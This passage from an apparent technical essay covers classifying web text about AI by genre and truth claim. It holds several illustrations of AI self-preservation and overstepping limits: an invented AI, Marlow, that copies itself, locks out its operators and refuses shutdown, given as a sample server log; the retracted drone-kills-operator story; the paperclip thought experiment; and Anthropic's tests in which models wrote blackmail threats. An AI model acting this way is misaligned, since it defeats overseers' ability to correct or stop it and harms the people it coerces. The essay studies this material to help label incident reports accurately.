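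The score of 0.998 for fan fiction against Reddit is the least convincing, because the classifier may have learned to tell two websites apart. The fan fiction came from the 15 most popular fandoms on one site, in stories of 2,000 to 10,000 words. The Reddit texts came from forums where users are asked for true stories, with questions such as "What is your scariest real life story?" The five strongest categories in this comparison were feelings, competition, relations, natural phenomena and possessions. They did not include bodies or touching, which marked fiction elsewhere.

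A web crawl also contains travel diaries, sermons, court reports and product reviews written as narratives, and nobody has sorted its pages into novels and memoirs. Fiction is also rare in a crawl, which lowers precision. The F1 of nearly 80% for CORE's short stories is a better guide to how well a classifier would do on web pages, though it is probably still optimistic.

### When only the invention differs

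To find out whether invention itself affects how a story is written, researchers need true and invented stories on the same topics and in the same form. Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,854 diary-like stories of this kind in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*. Some crowd workers wrote about something that had happened to them, and others made up a story on the same topic.

The researchers measured how much each sentence follows from the sentences before it, which they call sequentiality. For a sentence *s* in a story on topic *T*, with *h* standing for the earlier sentences, it is

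c = −(1/|s|) × [log p(s | T) − log p(s | T, h)]

Here |s| is the length of the sentence, and the probabilities come from the language model GPT-3. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a log probability of −40 given only the topic and −30 given the earlier sentences as well. Its sequentiality is −(1/10) × (−40 + 30), or 1. Invented stories scored higher on average, probably because someone describing a real wedding includes events that don't follow from what came before, which someone making one up tends to leave out. When people retold their true stories months later, the scores moved closer to those of invented stories.

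The true stories contained more concrete words and more words for time, space and motion, but in the HathiTrust pages, motion verbs were among the strongest signs of fiction. So vivid physical detail can be a sign of truth when comparing true diaries with invented ones, and a sign of fiction when comparing novels with history books. The signs in the table above seem to reflect the conventions of literary storytelling more than invention itself.

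Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on 5,506 stories from the same collection, about half of them true. A simple model that counted words was right 57.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a fine-tuned language model reached 80.6%. When the researchers trained the language model on true and false opinions and plans instead, its accuracy on the stories fell to 54%, so what it learns about invention from one kind of text helps little with another. Sap and colleagues found more words about thinking in the true stories, but Loconte and colleagues found more in the invented ones.

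An invented diary entry presented as true is not fiction. Like a hoax, it has the truth claim Happened. The same applies to many of the doubtful stories on Reddit. Michet's blog post *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit* describes sagas of family and workplace conflict that readers enjoy debating even while others keep pointing out that they are fake.

Other stories on Reddit are openly invented. On the forum r/WritingPrompts, users post premises and others reply with short stories. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) builds on a collection of 300,000 of these stories, some in the first person. A first-person story from that forum could look like a confession posted elsewhere on the site. Both have the same web domain, so an engineer who saves only "reddit.com" discards the best clue, the forum name later in the address.

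### Asking a language model to find fiction

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used the language model o4-mini to find requests for fiction in 573,453 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. To save money, they first set aside conversations with phrases such as "cover letter" or "python". They then gave the model the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation, a definition of fiction and one worked example. The model marked 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction.

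The researchers labelled 300 random conversations by hand and agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.90. The model had a precision of 97% and a recall of 94% against their shared labels. A simple search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" found almost as many conversations as the model, but only about half of them were the same ones.

Their definition covers anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", including speculative scenarios and alternate histories. Their example is a user asking what would have happened if Arya Stark, a character in *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady. The prompt also told the model to include a conversation when unsure. This broad definition suits researchers looking for fiction in unexpected places, but it would work poorly for sorting writing about AI. A request to suppose that Marlow escapes and work out why would count as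 fiction, as would a request for a dated forecast of the escape. The definition merges Invented with Supposed and May happen, and the 97% measures how well the model applied that merged class. An engineer who used it to remove fiction would also remove thought experiments and forecasts.

Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*. They searched a larger release of the same chat logs for prompts that ask for invented characters, events, dialogue or scenes in narrative form, excluding essays, reports, analysis and roleplay. Their model flagged 275,635 prompts, 10.8% of the total. On 100 hand-labelled prompts, it found every story request but had a precision of only 0.78, which would mean that about 61,000 of the flagged prompts are not story requests. The two precision figures aren't a fair test of the definitions, because the second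 team used a different, fairly small model and counted prompts instead of conversations. The 100 prompts may also have included so few stories that the 0.78 depends on very few cases.

The 97% would be hard to repeat on web pages even with a better definition, because people who want a story from a chatbot usually ask for one, whereas a finished story is seldom labelled as fiction. Also, about 2% of the users who asked for fiction in the chat logs produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and a single video game, *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, accounts for 11.5% of the fiction conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations therefore tests the model largely on the habits of a few people. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

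Fiction is much rarer in a crawl than in these logs. The published figures imply that the model wrongly marked about 1.6% of the other conversations as fiction. If it made mistakes at the same rate on a million web pages, 3,000 of them fiction, it would find 2,820 of the fiction pages and wrongly mark about 15,700 other pages, a precision of 15%. The 1.6% comes from only about three mistakes, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

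### Fan fiction without its packaging

Fan fiction should be the easiest kind of fiction to find on the web because its writers label it so thoroughly. On Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, they tag stories in enough detail that readers can search for an exact combination of characters, plot and mood. If the Marlow scene were part of a longer story there, its page might contain the following clues.

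| Clue | Invented example | What it is evidence of | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site address | A page on a fan-fiction archive | Fiction, though such archives also host essays | Survives only if someone saves it separately |
| Tags | "Rogue AI, Slow Burn, Alternate Universe" | Fiction of a particular kind | Easily lost along with menus and links |
| Disclaimer | "I don't own Marlow or the show" | Characters borrowed from someone else's fiction | May survive if it is in the main text |
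| Author's note | "Sorry this is late, I had exams" | A work published in instalments | May survive if it is in the main text |
| Chapter heading | "Chapter 14: Rotterdam" | A long work, possibly a memoir or a textbook | Usually survives |

The web address and the tags are the strongest evidence, but they are also the easiest to lose. The archive's tags are better labels than a crowd worker's guess because the story's author chose them and knows whether it is invented. An engineer can use them to label thousands of training pages at almost no cost.

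A classifier trained on complete pages may learn to recognise the tags, summary and notes around a story instead of its prose. If these take up 300 of the 512 tokens it receives, only 212 tokens of story remain, and the classifier could score very well by recognising the word "disclaimer". It might well mislabel a scene that somebody copied into a forum without the surrounding text. The test score would not reflect this weakness, since the test pages would also include that text.

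A simple precaution is to make two copies of every fan-fiction page, one complete and one with only the story. Both copies must go into the same set, training or test. The engineer can then report an F1 score for each version. The difference between the scores shows how much the classifier depends on labels that a crawl may have removed.

Even when the material surrounding a text has been removed, the prose offers some evidence of whether it is fiction. A chapter from the middle of a novel often starts without explaining who the characters are, which is rare in reports. The names of well-known characters also help, but reviews and essays mention HAL 9000 too, so a name is evidence of topic more than of genre.

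Packaging that survives can also mislead. An author's note might truthfully explain that a company saw an AI model threaten an employee in a test, while the story on the same page is entirely invented. Annotators should still mark the page Invented, because its main events are made up.

### Fiction in the form of a document

Some writers avoid the usual signs of fiction on purpose. Contributors to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site, write many of their entries as the files of an imaginary organisation. A story about Marlow could take the form of a server log:

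> 03:10:02 Shutdown requested by operator D. Kemp
>
> 03:10:05 Outbound copy started, host RTM-2
>
> 03:10:41 Operator accounts locked
>
> 03:10:42 Shutdown request refused

The log describes no one's perceptions, body or thoughts, and it contains no dialogue. A log of a real incident could contain exactly the same lines. If the writer added "03:10:43 I am not ready", most people would guess it was fiction, but a careful writer might leave that line out.

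The closest experiment on this problem is a small one by Piper and Zhou. They asked GPT-4 for 100 made-up stories that used many historical dates, dealt with social groups instead of individual characters, and never described anyone's body or appearance. These features normally suggest non-fiction. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books recognised none of the 100 as fiction. It also missed about a third of the ordinary short stories that GPT-4 wrote without these instructions.

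Another classifier, trained on folk tales and contemporary non-fiction, correctly labelled 99.5% of the disguised stories. Piper and Zhou conclude that fiction of this kind is still easy to detect with the right training data. That conclusion goes too far, because every text in the test was fiction. A classifier that labelled a text as fiction whenever it didn't resemble a modern non-fiction book would have done just as well, but it would also have mislabelled a real server log. A fair test would mix invented logs and reports with real ones on the same subjects. The GPT-4 texts also still read as stories, without the layout or technical language of a document, so a convincing fake log could be harder to detect.

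Encyclopedia entries about fictional things are a different case. A fan wiki might state that HAL 9000 is a computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is true of the film, and then that HAL became operational in Urbana, Illinois, which is true only inside it. Gupta and colleagues didn't count encyclopedic requests about existing fiction as requests for fiction, which makes sense for classifying the kind of writing a user wants. With separate fields for genre and truth claim, the page can be labeled as an encyclopedia article whose main events are Invented. That keeps it out of a collection of incident reports without mislabeling it as a short story.

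An engineer should collect invented logs and reports from sites that openly publish them as fiction, and pair them with real incident logs and engineers' accounts of what went wrong. Without the real examples, the classifier could learn that any log of an AI misbehaving is fiction and discard real incident reports. When the text and the web address don't show whether a log is fiction, the right label is "Cannot tell", and a person should look for a second source before anyone counts the log as an incident.

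## Telling news reports from opinion and satire

People who collect AI incidents usually start from news articles rather than server logs. A search for those articles also returns columns that retell a report to argue from it, and spoofs that copy a report's form. The Marlow report and the Marlow column share eleven consecutive words, from "copied itself" to "its operators", so a classifier has to use the surrounding text to tell the two apart.

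| Signal | Marlow report | Marlow column | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "the company that runs it said" | None for the escape itself | Columnists cite sources too |
| Date and place | "ROTTERDAM, March 9", "on Tuesday" | None | Press releases also open this way |
| Tense | Past in every main verb | Past, then "calls" and "see" | Stories and memoirs use the past as well |
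| Evaluative words | None | "glitch", which is the company's word | Reports quote angry people |
| First person | None | "I see it as a reason" | Many editorials avoid "I" |
| Argument | None | The escape is a reason to keep Marlow off | Some news analysis argues too |

Quotations cause much of the difficulty in telling news reports from opinion. A reporter who quotes a critic calling something "reckless" hasn't given an opinion, but a program that counts evaluative words will still count that one. *Fact vs. Opinion*, by Alhindi, Muresan and Preoţiuc-Pietro, therefore measures sentiment and verb tense only outside quotation marks. This helps with direct quotation, but not with a sentence like "The company calls that a glitch", which reports someone else's opinion without quotation marks.

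CORE's coders also found it hard to separate news from opinion. Laippala and colleagues report that roughly a fifth of the pages labelled Opinion are also labelled Narrative, and that the labels Opinion blog and News report often occur together. Both labels are probably correct for many of those pages, since bloggers tend to retell the news before commenting on it. Yet most experiments on news and opinion give each article only one label, taken from the newspaper section where it appeared.

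### Three classes in SemEval-2023 Task 3

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. In one part of the 2023 competition's Task 3, teams had to label news articles as reporting, opinion or satire. They had training articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. They were also tested on Spanish, Greek and Georgian, for which they had no training articles.

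The organisers ranked teams by macro F1, and the German articles show why that was sensible. Schmidt-Colberg, Burkard and colleagues (2025), in *Function Words as Stable Features for German Opinion Articles Classification*, count only 27 news reports and 86 opinion pieces. A program that labelled all 113 as opinion would be right 76% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.86 for opinion and 0 for news, which gives a macro F1 of 0.43. Including satire as a third class would lower that to below 0.3.

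*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a fact-checking tool that uses a classifier with the same three classes. The classifier's macro F1 is 0.49 and its micro F1 is 0.57, averaged over languages that include some missing from its training data. These scores are better than guessing but far too low for deciding which pages to remove from a corpus. Results in English may well be better than the average.

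The tool's definitions are also a poor fit for sorting writing about AI. Under them, opinionated news tends to use persuasive or propagandistic techniques, while objective reporting covers the relevant facts and perspectives, so a calm, fair column might count as reporting and a one-sided report as opinion. These definitions make sense for people looking for manipulation, but defining the classes by purpose would better suit someone who wants to know whether a page reports an event or argues about one.

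### When a classifier learns the publisher

Newspapers have habits that have nothing to do with genre. One prints its editorials without a byline, and another ends each column with a line about the author. If all the training articles come from one newspaper, a classifier can learn that newspaper's habits and score very well on its other articles.

Alhindi and colleagues tested for this by training several classifiers on 3,502 *Wall Street Journal* articles, half news and half editorials or letters to the editor. They first deleted sentences with giveaway phrases such as "your editorial". Then they tested the classifiers on 1,000 more *Journal* articles and on two sets of 2,000 *New York Times* articles, one about defence and one about medicine.

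One of their classifiers used only an article's argument structure, not its words. They first trained a model on 300 editorials in which people had marked the role of each passage. This model labeled each sentence as a claim, a premise (evidence such as statistics, testimony and anecdotes) or neither. In the Marlow column, "I see it as a reason to keep Marlow off for good" is a claim, and the nine hours are a premise. A second model then classified the article as news or opinion using only the order of these labels.

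| What the classifier used | *Wall Street Journal* | *New York Times*, defence | *New York Times*, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text, with BERT | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tense, sentiment, punctuation and similar counts | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Shares of claims and premises | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Order of claims and premises | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The figures are average F1 scores. Anyone who had tested BERT only on the *Journal* would have thought the problem solved.

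Even the 0.79 overstates BERT's ability to tell news from opinion, because the opinion class included letters. On the defence articles, BERT scored 0.98 at separating news from letters but only 0.63 at separating news from editorials. The classifier based on the order of claims and premises scored 0.90 on those editorials. The editorial score matters more for newspaper columns about AI, which are much closer to editorials than to letters.

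However, the drop isn't due only to the change of newspaper. Each *Times* set covers a single topic, so the topic changed too, and the period may have as well, since the *Journal* articles date from 1987 to 1989.

More varied training data removed most of the problem. When Alhindi and colleagues trained BERT on 6,386 articles from ten American publishers, it scored 0.93 on new articles from those publishers and 0.90 on articles from a Canadian newspaper that was not in the training data. Adding argument structure raised the Canadian score to 0.91, a gain of about eight articles in 836. The argument model is hardly worth the extra work for someone with pages from many publishers, but it is more useful when all the labelled examples come from one or two.

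The argument model was trained on editorials, in which nearly every sentence is part of the argument, so it tends to label ordinary news sentences as premises. The researchers suspect that it overestimates how much evidence news stories contain. It could also misclassify a column as news if ten paragraphs retell an incident and two argue about it.

#### Separating publisher from topic

Schmidt-Colberg and colleagues collected 600 German articles, half news and half opinion, from 48 online publishers, and had at least two people read each news article to check that it was neutral. They trained a support vector machine on weighted word counts and split the articles into training and test data in three ways. The first split was random, the second had no publisher in both sets, and the third had no topic in both sets.

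| Words used | Random split | New publishers | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Function words only | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Everything except function words | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Function words, such as prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, carry little meaning alone. They work equally well on new topics, probably because a columnist needs "but", "should" and "if" whatever the subject. A classifier that uses all words loses two points on new publishers and eight on new topics. That loss matters for classifying writing about AI, because a classifier trained on CORE's pages from 2012 has seen very little on the topic.

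The dataset is small and may be biased. Only 16 of the 48 publishers supplied opinion pieces, so in a random split a classifier can still use a publisher's habits as a clue. Wire copy, text that a news agency sends to many publishers, also made the task easier. When the team removed it, the classifier that used all words fell to 0.61 on a random split. Its recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.72 for opinion are typical of a classifier that labels almost everything opinion. The function-word classifier stayed at 0.86.

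Outlet names work as clues in CORE too. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, trained XLM-R on CORE 100 times and calculated which words pushed it most strongly towards each main register. The top 15 for Narrative included "newswire", "afp", "reuters", "bundesliga" and "kardashians". Those for Opinion included "weblog", "forbes" and "disclaimer". A word with a strong effect can rank high even if it occurs on few pages, so the ranking doesn't show how often the classifier depends on it. But a Marlow column that mentions Reuters could well get a higher Narrative score as a result, and a fan-fiction writer's disclaimer could push a story towards Opinion.

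Some datasets can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognise genres or only their sources. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) lists a corpus of almost 1.7 million texts in which every genre has its own source. The argumentative texts come from a collection of hyperpartisan news, and the news texts come from a newswire archive. A classifier that learned to recognise the newswire would get every news label right. No train-test split would reveal this, because holding out the newswire would leave no news to train on.

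An engineer who wants a test by publisher should therefore:

1. Remove duplicates first. Many sites print the same agency report, so a split by web domain can leave identical text on both sides.
2. Collect both reports and opinion pieces from each publisher.
3. Put all of a publisher's pages in either the training set or the test set.
4. Report the F1 score beside the score from a random split, with editorials and letters separate.

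Opinion articles are easy to label when their web addresses contain "/opinion/", but only some newspapers' addresses do. Alhindi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 41% of publishers label their article types.

### Why satire looks like news

Satire copies the form of news because the joke depends on the contrast between a sober report and a ridiculous event. An invented spoof of the Marlow report might begin:

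> ROTTERDAM, March 9 — An AI system that locked out its operators on Tuesday let them back in after they agreed to its cookies, the company that runs it said. "We clicked 'accept all'," said a spokesman, who now reports to the system.

The spoof has the city, the date, the past tense and a named kind of source. It makes no argument, and its only first person is inside a quotation, as in many real reports. It matches a report on every signal in the first table, so a classifier that separates news from opinion would probably label it news. CORE has no satire category among its 47 subregisters, so the coders may well have labelled spoofs as News report.

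The remaining signs of satire are mostly in the content. Officials admit things that real officials would deny, and trivial causes have enormous effects. A chatty phrase in a formal sentence can also be a sign. A reader has to know how companies normally behave to notice the first two signs, and events in AI are now strange enough that absurdity is weaker evidence than it used to be. The site's name is much stronger evidence, because satire sites publish almost nothing but satire and newspapers publish very little of it. This makes the publisher problem worse for satire.

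The supplement to *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (McHardy, Adel and Klinger, 2019) quotes a German satirical article that opens "Erfurt (dpo)". Real German news reports often open with a city and "dpa", the initials of the national news agency. The satire site *Der Postillon* signs its articles "dpo" instead. A classifier could identify every article from that site by those three letters without learning anything about satire.

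McHardy and colleagues tried to prevent this with adversarial training, which penalises a model for learning something unwanted. In the usual arrangement, two small networks share one representation of the text. One predicts whether the article is satire, the other predicts which publication printed it, and training adjusts the shared part to reduce

L = L_satire − λ × L_publication

Each L on the right measures how wrong a prediction is, and λ sets the weight of the publication loss. Because of the minus sign, training adjusts the shared part to make the publication harder to predict, while still training the publication network to predict it.

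On a large set of German articles, the model became considerably worse at identifying the publication but stayed about as good at identifying satire. The researchers also report that it paid more attention to the language of satire. This is encouraging, but a similar score on familiar publications doesn't show that the model would do better on a satire site it had never encountered. If each publication prints only satire or only news, the method also can't remove all information about the publication without removing the model's ability to identify satire, because knowing that an article is satire narrows down who published it.

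The two-field scheme proposed earlier can handle satire without another genre. The Marlow spoof is a News report whose truth claim is Invented. Spoofs are seldom identified as such, so annotators would need an extra instruction to mark the main events as Invented if an ordinary reader who knows the subject would take the piece as a joke. A spoof that fools most of its readers should go to a third annotator, along with the site name.

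### Asking a current language model

A general-purpose language model is trained on text from thousands of newspapers and satire sites, so it should depend less on one publisher's habits than a classifier trained on a few thousand articles. The published evidence is promising but limited, and it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models short definitions of eight web genres and no examples. The fine-tuned X-GENRE classifier beat most of them on genre, with the clearest lead on the South Slavic pages. The team had removed the harder pages from that set, which may have helped the classifier. The test also provides little evidence about news and opinion in particular, since only about seven of the 80 Slovenian pages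 and about one of the 80 Macedonian pages were opinion.

The fine-tuned classifier was much faster than the language models. On a related task, labelling the topics of parliamentary speeches, it took 0.02 seconds per text, while most language models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. The paper describes most of the models as three to seven times slower, but by its own figures they were 30 to 70 times slower. Processing a million pages one at a time would take under six hours with the classifier and 64 days with GPT-5. An engineer could still use GPT-5 on the few thousand pages that a fast classifier had marked as possible incident reports.

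*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort celebrity news articles into entertainment gossip, hard news, opinion and promotion. On a sample of 400, the model agreed with two human coders' shared labels 93% of the time. The coders' agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.86, far above CORE's 0.47. The 93% pools all four classes, so it doesn't measure performance on opinion alone, but it does suggest that a current model can apply a short list of well-defined news genres about as consistently as people do.

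In Lai's main experiment, the models instead had to judge from the text alone whether each article was real or fake. On the real articles, two of the four models made many more mistakes about gossip than about hard news.

| Model | Real gossip called fake | Real hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind of article fake, with no meaningful difference between the two kinds. This alone doesn't show that they are good judges, since a model that labeled every article real would also never call a real article fake.

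Writing style alone does not seem to explain why models label real gossip articles as fake. When Lai had 50 such articles rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek-V3.2 still labeled 10% of them fake, and GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. Lai found two recurring themes in the models' stated reasons: nobody can verify claims about private life, and entertainment journalism is unreliable as a genre. Both could plausibly affect how models classify reports of AI incidents, which often happen inside a company and reach the public through one unnamed employee, but nobody seems to have tested this.

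DeepSeek-V3.2 was even worse at recognising fake articles. It identified 51% of 347 fake entertainment articles and accepted the rest as real. When Lai asked again about the 249 real gossip articles it had called fake, it changed its answer on 94. Those articles were probably harder to judge than most, but an answer that changes on a second try is no basis for deciding that an event took place. The model could reliably identify the kind of article but could not tell from the text whether the article was true.

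### From a news article to an incident record

Two organisations turn news about AI into lists of incidents, and they define an incident differently.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defined an **AI incident** as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defined an **AI hazard** as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident but hasn't.

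The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can open a record before anyone has proved what happened. A risk that has not yet caused an event is classed as an "issue" instead.

| Event as reported | OECD | AI Incident Database |
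|---|---|---|
| Marlow locks out its operators for nine hours, and no harm follows | Hazard | Incident if the editors judge that harm was close, otherwise perhaps an issue |
| Marlow also runs the cranes at a port, which closes for nine hours | Incident | Incident |
| A security firm finds a flaw that would let Marlow lock out its operators | Hazard | Issue |

The OECD's incident monitor can cover far more articles than the AI Incident Database because it processes them automatically. It collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and uses software to classify the event as an incident or a hazard. Anyone can submit an article to the database, where human editors read each one and decide whether it describes a new incident or one already recorded. They then attach it to a numbered record with a date and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims.

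Suppose the Marlow report comes from a news agency and 30 websites print it. A classifier correctly labels all 30 articles "News report". The monitor groups them into one event, and an editor at the database opens a record. Two days later, the company announces that an engineer had started the copy by hand as a backup, and that a faulty network switch had locked everyone out. Marlow had done nothing, but the reporter was honest and had a source, so "News report" is still the right label for every article. The label also doesn't help identify false reports that begin when a journalist mistakes a hypothetical for a real event.

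Before the correction, checking the pages against the incident record would have made the error seem true, because the record cites the same article. A match between them counts one source twice, and the 30 copies add no independent evidence. After the correction, the check is useful only if somebody has updated the record.

Incident records also group pages about the same event, so an engineer doesn't count 30 pages about one escape as 30 escapes. They include dates and names, so an engineer can match an opinion column that has neither to the report it discusses. An editor is also likely to notice a spoof. But the records miss recent events, events that no journalist covered, and failures that a company fixed before anyone was hurt. Their coverage in languages other than English is probably thinner.

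Suppose 100 pages are labelled News report, each about a different alleged incident, and 80 of those incidents really happened. If the records include 50 of the 80 real incidents and 5 of the 20 false ones, keeping only the matched pages raises precision from 0.80 to 50/55, or 0.91. But it also discards the pages about the other 30 real incidents, which lowers recall from 1 to 0.63.

An engineer should therefore leave an unmatched page's truth claim as Happened, rather than mark the page as false, and record the evidence in a separate field. That field would have one value for pages with no other source, another for pages whose incident record cites only the same reporting, and a third for pages with independent support. Independent support would include a court filing, a regulator's findings or a second reporter's interview with someone who was there, but not another website's copy of the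 agency story.

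## Thought experiments, forecasts and tests mistaken for events

Some false incident reports begin as descriptions of a thought experiment, a forecast or a staged test. As people retell these descriptions, they leave out the words that identify them as such. Four of the five cases below could be misreported this way. The fifth was a real event, but a reader could easily mistake accounts of it for fiction.

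### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised his talk for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In their account, a drone in a simulated test earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. They quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation".

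That account's truth claim is Happened, because it is in the past tense and quotes an official in a position to know, who says "we". The word "simulated" limits the claim but doesn't make it a supposition, since running a simulation is also an event. As Channel 4 pointed out, nobody had suggested that a real operator died.

A widely shared tweet said that the Air Force had trained a drone and that "The AI then started attacking the human operators." According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the tweet mentioned a simulation only in an attached screenshot. Software that extracts text would keep the claim but drop the screenshot that qualified it.

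On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson denying that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run, so the correction depends on the word of Hamilton and the Air Force, but the only known source of the claim had withdrawn it.

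Other publishers corrected their pages unevenly. Vice updated its article three times in under 11 hours, first putting quotation marks around "kills", then adding the denial, then adding that Hamilton had misspoken. A web address is usually good evidence of genre, but the article's address still describes a rogue drone that kills its operator in a simulated test, a claim the article no longer makes. PC Gamer put a correction above its original story, and Willison (2023) quoted the Society's account with a one-line update underneath. Splitting either page will produce a piece that contains the drone story without the correction.

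A copy saved before the correction should keep the label Happened, because it presents the story as fact. The retraction should be recorded in the separate evidence field, which needs another value for claims that the original source has withdrawn. A corrected copy should be labelled Supposed, even though its opening sentences report a real event, an officer's retraction of a story.

### A forecast written as a story

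Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* online in April 2025, introducing it as a scenario that "represents our best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI. They also say on the website that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material in an engaging style. After the introduction, readers follow events in order, as they would in a novel.

The authors did not expect every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says they had to choose specific goals for the AIs in the story, although any choice was unlikely to be right. He recalls giving theirs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A story can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the exact sequence had at most that chance. The authors offered the story as an example of how things might go, so its truth claim is May happen.

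The year in the title is also easy to misunderstand. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event these chances:

| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | 100% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A reporter who writes that the forecaster "expects" the event in 2027 omits the forecaster's 70% probability that it won't have happened by the end of that year.

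The press did not always keep these distinctions clear. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says the team named 2027 as the year AI would achieve fully autonomous coding, then adds that this was a "most likely" guess. Anyone who quotes only the first half of that sentence presents the guess as a prediction. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complains of "substantial errors" in news coverage and separates its members' overall forecasts from its models' outputs.

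The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the work "a detailed fictional scenario". That fairly describes how it reads, but an annotator who relied on the word "fictional" would wrongly choose Invented. A better test is what would count as a mistake. Strong evidence that nothing like the scenario could happen would show that its authors were wrong, but the same evidence would not be a reason to call a novel mistaken.

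*AI 2027* presents its supporting research in separate supplements, which Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits with turning a "cool story" into a contribution to a debate. A crawl would probably store these supplements as separate documents, so a classifier would have to label the page that looks most like fiction without the best evidence that it is not fiction.

### The paperclip maximiser

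The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence could have any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist attempts to change that goal. He added that a mistake by well-meaning programmers could produce such a machine, which would then turn the Earth and parts of space into paperclip factories.

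Bostrom's argument would fail if great intelligence ruled out pointless goals, but not if nobody ever built a paperclip machine. The right label for the passage is therefore Supposed, even though Bostrom used the passage to warn about a real risk. AI 2027 is closer to a forecast because its authors chose events they thought plausible, while Bostrom chose paperclips because the goal is absurd.

Vice retold the thought experiment near the end of its drone article. The retelling begins with Bostrom, who "asks us to imagine" a powerful AI told to make paperclips. In the next sentences, the AI "will" use up its resources, then beg, cheat, lie or steal to get more, and anyone in its way "will be removed". The word "imagine" makes all of this hypothetical, but a program that processes one sentence at a time would find several unqualified predictions.

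The article now contains a retracted story, a thought experiment and several real events, including one in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for a court filing that cited made-up cases, so no single truth claim covers the whole article. An engineer who needs more than a rough label should split it by event and label each part.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's blackmail tests are harder to label because they combine invented circumstances with real behaviour. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into "hypothetical corporate environments" where they could send emails. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that "Summit Bridge", the company in one experiment, was fictional, and that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Anthropic later trained models on stories to try to prevent them from failing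 these tests.

| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| The company, its employees and the affair | Invented |
| The plan to replace the model | Invented |
| The model's decision to write a threat | Happened |
| Harm to an employee | None, since the employee did not exist |

The press can report this accurately. Fortune (2025) said the behaviour occurred in "fictional test scenarios" and added that the researchers had deliberately limited the models' choices. The limits matter because such a test shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in real use.

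On a personal web page, Sluijs retells the test as the "Summit Bridge incident", with a minute-by-minute timeline. The words "fictional scenario" do appear, but in a header line above the timeline. An annotator could miss that line and add the fictional executive to a list of blackmail victims, or could notice it, mark the whole page Invented and discard a record of what a real model did.

The label should be Happened, with a note that the people affected were part of a staged test. The same label would fit the version of the drone story that the Society first published.

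### The break-in at Hugging Face

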